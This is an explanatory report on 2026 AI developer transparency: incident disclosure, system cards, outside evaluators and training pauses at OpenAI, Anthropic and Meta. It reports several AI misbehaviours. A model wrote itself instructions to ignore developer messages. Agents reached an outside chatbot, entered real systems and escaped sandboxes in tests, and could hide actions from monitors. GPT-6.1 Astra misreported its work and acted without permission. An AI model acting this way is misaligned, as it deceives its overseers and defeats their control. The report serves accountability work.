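On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six earlier incidents. The policy covers incidents at every stage from development to public use, even if they harmed no one and were not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). European rules already require reports of serious incidents, but these reports go to authorities, not the public, and the rules may not cover odd behaviour that does no measurable harm.

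Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI reports a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It reports a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties.

If the policy had existed in August and its deadlines had been counted from when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, the first would have fallen on 20 August and the second on 28 August, both well before the email of 10 September. But the breach involved a third party, so it would probably have gone into the third track, which has no fixed deadline. The policy therefore sets its strictest deadlines for the incidents that matter least to people outside OpenAI.

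OpenAI handles notice to victims separately. On 15 October its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the company contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He did not commit to a timeline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Victims found in OpenAI's review of past activity can choose whether the company names them. If it does not name them, it publishes a general account of what it found and did.

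Waiting for confidence is hard to reconcile with the lesson Kwon had described nine days earlier, since the wish for more facts had caused the Medicare delay. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". This is clearer, but it is also only a statement of intent. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report, and Australia has since accepted a recommendation to create one.

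A developer writing its own policy could set two deadlines. The first would give staff perhaps three days to tell the victim, starting when they have good reason to suspect a breach, even if unsure of the details. The second would determine when the developer publishes its account, and could give the victim a fixed period, such as 30 days, to repair its systems first. The policy should also name an official contact in each government, so that the notice doesn't go to a public mailbox.

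### How disclosure can mislead

A company can publish a lot of accurate information and still leave readers with the wrong impression. None of the six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September had significant consequences. OpenAI left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least five weeks. Holding it back was defensible, because the agency had taken the portal offline only the day before and was still investigating. But readers of the six reports could easily have concluded that the Hugging Face attack was the only serious case. A running count of third-party incidents still under investigation would correct that impression without identifying any victim.

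Incident reports also provide little evidence of how common a behaviour is. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model, while summarising its own work, had written itself instructions such as to ignore the developer's messages. Twenty-seven cases would be alarming in 1,000 summaries but much less so in 100 million. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

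Incident counts can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations after reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report. Companies should therefore publish how much they searched along with what they found.

#### Choosing the flattering test

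Test scores depend heavily on the conditions of the test. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses system cards into trading cards, lists a score of 99.9 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published that score in September 2026 and a second score of 62.7% with it. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages the model's memory. The higher-scoring run used memory features that OpenAI had designed, and the foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

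A developer gains from choosing the harness that gives the higher score on a games test, but it may gain from choosing a poor one for a hacking or weapons test, because a low score keeps the model below a capability threshold. A system card should therefore report the best result testers could get on dangerous abilities and describe the tools they used. Readers also need to know whether the model had seen the questions in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

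#### Silence about internal models

System cards usually describe the version of a model that customers will use, with its filters and refusal training in place. The model that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The system cards that OpenAI published before June 2026 contained little information about the system that caused the breach. The transparency index also leaves out internal models, because it scores each company on one publicly available flagship model.

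Anthropic's risk reports fill part of this gap, though months can pass between them. A company that doesn't want to describe an unreleased model could still publish a few facts that would help rivals very little: how many staff and automated agents use the model, what systems they can reach with it, and which safeguards it lacks that public models have.

#### Too much to read

Astra's system card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, and would take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Free Systems has collected 12 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic alone for models released between February and September 2026. Few customers or legislators will read all of that, and the most important judgement in a card may take up one sentence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that judgement was Anthropic's admission that its finding on automated AI research was uncertain.

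A developer could add a page at the front of each card listing each capability threshold, how close the model came to it, the weakest piece of evidence for that finding, and any test the developer has dropped or changed since the previous model. Shortening the cards might not help, because specialists need the detail to check the developer's reasoning.

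## Giving outside evaluators access

A system card contains only what the developer chose to put in it. Outside evaluators can ask for the evidence behind the card and may be able to tell the public if that evidence is weak. Their value depends mostly on terms the company sets before the work starts. These terms cover who picks and pays the evaluators, what they examine, how much they can see, whether they report before or after the company acts, who controls what they publish, and what happens if they find a problem.

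### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. Experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI having this control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October 2026 Reuters report on CNA. A company can invite back the evaluators whose last reports caused it the least trouble, and so benefit without corrupting anyone.

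Payment can also compromise an evaluator, since one that depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. METR, the non-profit that has reviewed Anthropic most often, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. But it does accept free model access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models) from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it still has a reason to keep those companies' goodwill.

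According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic wants evaluators to be competent and independent, which means they can't hold its shares or take its funding. These criteria don't cover some conflicts of interest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Since December 2025, Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Faculty may do excellent work, but Accenture gains when businesses trust Claude. Developers could avoid much of this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

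### What evaluators examine and how much they see

An evaluator may examine one chapter of a document, a broad question about the company, or a single incident. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered one event at OpenAI. A narrow scope suits a small specialist team, but the company then chooses the question as well as the evaluator. A biologist who notices weak monitoring may have no place in the review to mention it.

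METR's access at Anthropic has grown over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions so the reviewers could check whether the public version hid anything important. For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public text and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most of this information was still Anthropic's own account of itself.

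METR also worked from underlying data for the assessment it published on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data included results from three unreleased models, at least one of which finished training while METR was working. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

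Giving outsiders a powerful model also creates another place from which it can escape. Anthropic paused external cyber testing after Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. When it resumed, it imposed security requirements on outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. These requirements are a sensible precaution, though small evaluators may find them expensive to meet.

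### Before or after the decision

An outside evaluator has little chance of preventing a release by reporting just before it, and none by reporting afterward. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model came out. That might have been enough time to stop the release over a dramatic finding, but not to run a new round of experiments. METR published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, when customers had been using the model for about five weeks.

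Reviews of periodic reports also arrive late. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. If Anthropic published a report every three months, its fastest pace, the second review would have appeared about a week before the next report. A late review can still improve the company's next safety argument, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model before the review comes out.

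For internal deployment, evaluators would have to see the evidence before staff start using the model, when the public might not yet know it exists. This is one of the better reasons for having evaluators inside the company.

### Control over publication

A company can keep the right to veto an outside evaluator's report or to redact material from it. Anthropic held different rights in two METR engagements that ended within weeks of each other.

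| | Review of 20 October 2026 | Assessment of 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk hold up? | How much is AI accelerating Anthropic's research, and what might slow it? |
| Work | "Relatively lightweight" | 12 August to 29 October |
| Evidence | The internal August risk report only | Scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews |
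| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information, but left METR free to publish its overall conclusions |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR could disclose | That there were no redactions, and that its conclusions had not changed | That there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |

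Anthropic had greater formal power over the October review but removed nothing from it. Much more was removed from the November assessment because METR had learned much more. A company will want to keep more of a report secret when the evaluators have seen more of how it trains its models.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version included a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to METR's text, as republished by uncutnews, even making this table was difficult because describing some of the redactions would have revealed what they covered. thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration could continue.

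METR itself did not see everything either. Anthropic withheld a few pieces of relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews had a scope agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

METR reported that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about conflicting evidence as well as its honesty, and METR admits that they have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In METR's favour, thezvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

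Redactions don't always matter this much. Those in METR's GPT-5 evaluation covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report. Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, explained that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's right to disclose redactions lets readers tell which ones matter, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

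#### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the November assessment, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, published by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR had described. He thinks Anthropic made the right call but says it is still weighing the pros and cons. He adds that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

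The roadmap argument is strong for training methods, since a rival could copy a technique within weeks. It seems weaker for staff surveys, which show that something works but not how. Outsiders can't tell how much of each kind of material Anthropic removed. McCandlish has an interest here because he is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who approve its risk reports, and METR had found that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic was also two weeks from listing its shares.

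Someone with less at stake could read the unredacted version. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena it. Anthropic could also give it to a government institute or a second evaluator, under the same confidentiality terms, and ask them to report publicly whether each redaction was necessary.

### When the evaluator finds a problem

The only direct consequence of a bad finding is usually publicity. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but METR had no power to make Anthropic withdraw the conclusion or change its plans.

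Criticism can still have an effect. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 during METR's review, METR promised to publish an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. This gave Anthropic a reason to publish the revised text, although it risked only embarrassment if it didn't.

METR's assessment may also have influenced Anthropic's November decision on automated AI research, though the public record doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR published its findings. It had already warned investors that this might happen, but it also had access to METR's full report before the public did.

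A developer could agree in advance to do more. Suppose evaluators tell Heron's developer that its tests do not show the model is below the weapons threshold. Their contract could give the company 14 days to reply in writing and require it to treat Heron as past the threshold until they settle the dispute. Some companies already treat a model this way when they have doubts themselves. Doing the same when evaluators have doubts would give the evaluators some influence without letting them run the company.

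### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to a more permanent arrangement called embedded evaluators, in which outside assessors get nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes and finished models. Amodei considers this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

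Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in a post titled "An update on independent evaluators". Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also described three tiers of evaluator, which CNA summarises.

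| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

At the second and third tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices.

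These terms are better than those of either METR review in the table above, and Anthropic seems to have conceded some of them late. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR had publicly proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

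It isn't clear whether the new terms would have prevented the November redactions. McCandlish says that the earlier work was separate from the embedded programme, so the wider redaction right still applied to it. Under the new terms, Anthropic can redact material only in narrowly defined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as areas "such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, which may not be the full list. If the categories also include anything that might help a competitor, METR could face the same problem again. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the limits on its work, so its first report as an embedded evaluator will be a good test of the new terms.

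Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place supervisors permanently inside the largest banks. Those supervisors have more power than METR, because they can order a bank to change and the bank can't choose them or send them away. But METR can publish its conclusions, while American bank supervisors must keep most of what they learn confidential.

#### OpenAI and the other developers

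Sam Altman supported Amodei's proposal in September and pledged that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI has since announced its own programme with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with staff OpenAI has not approved. This rule seems stricter than Anthropic's approach. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

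This difference matters most to an employee who wants to report a failure that their manager would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI's rule may prevent leaks, but it will probably also keep that employee silent. OpenAI could keep its restrictions on trade secrets and still allow private conversations about safety.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation. An outside auditor can satisfy an agreement like this without working on site. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, so they too have some experience of giving outsiders access.

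### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review in some cases and treats it as a goal in others. In version 3.0, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic promised to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. Its own plan for models that can automate AI research includes review by at least one outsider. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached that capability threshold, so its next risk report should have an outside reviewer.

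Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. The regular briefings the Trust receives should help it judge when to request a review.

The trustees' power to reject an evaluator is a useful check on a company choosing its own critics. If Anthropic proposed an evaluator known for mild reports, the trustees could refuse. But they can only approve or reject Anthropic's choices, and few of them have the technical background to tell a rigorous evaluator from an agreeable one. They could ask Anthropic for three candidates, or consult a scientist with no connection to the company.

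Outside reviewers have so far each covered part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio is responsible for the chapter on weapons. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors that people miss, but it cannot count as an outside check because Anthropic trained Claude and Claude is the subject of the assessment.

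No one is required to judge how the parts fit together, as with OpenAI's divided preparedness work. The trust could use its power to request a review of the whole report.

### Government testing

A public institute can test models without depending on donations or company fees. The UK government set up the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. The institute can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which a charity like METR can't normally see. This gives the institute an advantage in judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a bomb.

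The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. In the American institute's tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had early warning, but the institutes didn't publish their results until about four weeks after the release, when customers were already using the model.

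The British institute relies on companies' cooperation, because no UK law requires a developer to hand over a model before release. A company could respond to an unwelcome finding by offering less testing time or a weaker version of the model in the next evaluation. METR is in a similar position, though companies probably find it more awkward to refuse a government than a charity.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced on the same day an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a report that embarrasses one of those companies. A government institute would be more credible if its scientists could publish without a minister's approval.

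The two kinds of evaluator can also check each other's work, but they are not fully independent. METR lists the UK institute as a partner and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Sharing methods saves effort, but if both rely on the same flawed test, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How independent the evaluators are

Money is probably the smaller worry with METR, since it refuses payment. But if Anthropic's founders and employees gave some of their shares to organisations working on AI safety, METR could end up depending on donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price. It could avoid this by refusing such gifts or publishing a list of large donors.

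Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small community. Beth Barnes founded METR after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind in 2024.

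This experience helps, because someone who has trained models knows which questions a company would prefer to avoid. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Moves from evaluators to AI companies are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to soften any criticism of it now. Evaluators' contracts could bar staff from joining a company for perhaps a year after reviewing it.

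Evaluators also keep their access only as long as the company consents. METR needs models for all its research, so a developer that took offence at one report could damage unrelated work by withdrawing access. A fixed term would help. If Anthropic guaranteed access for two years and had to give public reasons for ending it early, METR could publish a harsh report without putting the next one at risk.

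Evaluators are also scarce. METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in 2024, and was then the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Placing six people at each of the five main developers would have taken 30, more than its whole staff. Those teams would also have had to keep rivals' secrets from one another, so METR couldn't easily have moved its best specialist from Anthropic to OpenAI for a month.

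This scarcity gives METR some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a credible reviewer has few alternatives. It also leaves few people who could tell whether METR had made a mistake. Anthropic's lower tiers may help by giving newer evaluators experience, if the company promotes those that criticise it to higher tiers. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights once the current review ends.

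## Pausing training and holding back releases

The public can't see whether a training run has really stopped, but an evaluator working inside the company can check. This became important in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported pausing some of their work or holding back a model. Some of these measures stopped most work on a company's best models for days, while others delayed one product as research carried on.

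### The parts of a pause

An announcement that a company has "paused training" leaves out most of what an outsider needs to know. Suppose Heron's developer makes this announcement. A useful version would cover six points:

- the trigger, meaning the event or test result that led the company to stop;
- the work covered, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use or public release;
- the exemptions, such as safety research;
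- the conditions for restarting;
- the people who decide when to stop and restart;
- the outsiders who can confirm that the company did what it announced.

Heron's developer could truthfully announce a pause in training while its engineers used Heron every day to design the next model, if it didn't specify which work the pause covered and what was exempt.

The table applies these points to seven cases from 2026. The company itself made the decision in each case, so the table has no column for who decided.

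| Case | Trigger | Work covered | What continued | Restart or end | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The largest planned run waited longer | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Tighter security, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Nothing about the training |
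| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Security tests and repairs. Ended on 1 October | Nothing about the restart |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Plans to train other models from the same base | OpenAI cancelled the release | That the model was not on sale |
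| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | Danger to the public | General release, February to June | Sale of other Claude models | Release in June | That the public could not use it, but not when it was ready |
| Anthropic, training environments | Security and alignment concerns | Higher-risk environments, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | Not stated | Nothing |
| Anthropic, next frontier model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining, moved from November to January | Small-scale research | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress | Nothing so far |
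| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | Release | Not stated | Not stated | Little, without a published schedule |

Only OpenAI's slowdown of Astra clearly followed a written rule. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so its later delays were voluntary. A company can start a voluntary pause without waiting for proof of danger and can end it whenever it chooses.

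### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's August pause was a series of restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

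According to OpenAI, Astra had played no part in the break-in. But on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. Staff were moving safety and alignment work first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued in the meantime.

OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, but it did not specify how much would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra six days later.

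The August changes included a rule for much shorter pauses. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to halt the activity. The following month, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and the job kept running for more than two hours after the alert. Unless OpenAI had put the alert in a lower category, its staff took far longer than the rule allowed.

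That incident, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates to 20 September, led to the second pause. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this publicly 22 days later, on 23 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other companies. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors,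 though there could still be routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

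OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment concerns. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI kept the expensive pretraining and hoped to train other models from the same base.

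Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, but this makes the decision weaker evidence of restraint, because a model that misleads customers about its work is a poor product as well as a safety problem. Holding back a model that customers wanted, and that failed only a safety test they would never notice, would be stronger evidence.

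### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's longest known release delay was for Claude Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it called the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group gained access to it the same day, even though Anthropic was withholding it from sale.

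Over the summer Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. It disclosed the pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

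Amodei had called for a general slowdown three days earlier. His essay linked to an open letter on pacing by employees of frontier AI companies, so some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

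*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, presents Anthropic's latest measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

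A delay reduces risk only if the company uses the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. The staff moves are more convincing evidence than the count of security issues, which means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

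Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. According to Tech Trenches, the releases are on hold until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic's other new measure limits how soon a model can be used to develop its successor. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. They can still use it for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, which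 would give people more time to study each model before it is used to develop the next one.

From July to October 2026, Anthropic finished training a new internal model roughly once a month. The table shows the effect of each waiting period if a new model arrived every 30 days and the rule covered every model.

| Waiting period | Age of the newest model that capabilities researchers could use | Average age | Newer models still waiting |
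|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–30 days | 15 days | None |
| 14 days | 14–44 days | 29 days | One, for 14 days in every 30 |
| 60 days | 60–90 days | 75 days | Two |
| 90 days | 90–120 days | 105 days | Three |

With a 14-day wait, researchers would have the newest model for about half of each month, while a 60-day wait would mean they always used a model at least two generations old. In practice the law would probably affect fewer models, because not every monthly model would be significantly more capable than the last. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone.

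The exemption will need careful definition. Using a new model to build better monitoring for training runs is clearly safety work, but using it to speed up the software that runs all of a company's experiments would help capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line itself and that Amodei did not promise a log of which jobs used a new model.

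The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much these measures would delay dangerous abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports median estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

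The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect in this model, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short wait applied to every model would matter more than starting one training run late.

### What the delays cost

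OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's total computing power, monitoring would need about another 6%. Unlike a pause, this extra use of computing power continues for as long as the monitoring does.

Pauses also use staff time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, which is only a few hours' revenue for OpenAI. The lost engineering work may well have been worth more than the computing power.

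Anthropic's largest loss from holding back Mythos may be in its lead over other companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He did not put a dollar value on that loss, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue an earlier release would have brought.

Amodei has also called the six-week pretraining delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead and about 12% of a 12-month lead. This doesn't contradict the AI Futures estimate, because Amodei is measuring Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is measuring when dangerous AI arrives.

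The stock market showed no sign of expecting a large cost. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. However, the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, for several reasons:

- Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new base model, so attentive investors knew of it.
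- Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.
- Amodei's essay also contained good commercial news. It described Claude helping Anthropic to replace outside software, and Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

### Doubts about the delays

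Tech Trenches questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pretraining delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the company is the only source for the dates.

METR's staff inside Anthropic could report the original schedule, the date pretraining starts, and whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during its 14 days. None of this would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, so the company would have little reason to redact it. Until METR publishes such a check, Amodei's delay does not meet his own definition of pacing.

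Another complaint in the newsletter is that Anthropic kept selling new products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. The complaint is fair, although delaying pretraining would affect products only months later. The pause in general releases is a more direct response, and it will become more convincing if Anthropic keeps it while rivals overtake its current models.

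Some critics think the warnings are self-serving because they keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any announcement would fall close to a launch.

Others think that slowing down is harmful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that incumbents would write the rules aimed at frontier companies and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That objection applies more to Amodei's proposed law than to a voluntary delay, which gives smaller companies time to catch up. But large rivals can use that time too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

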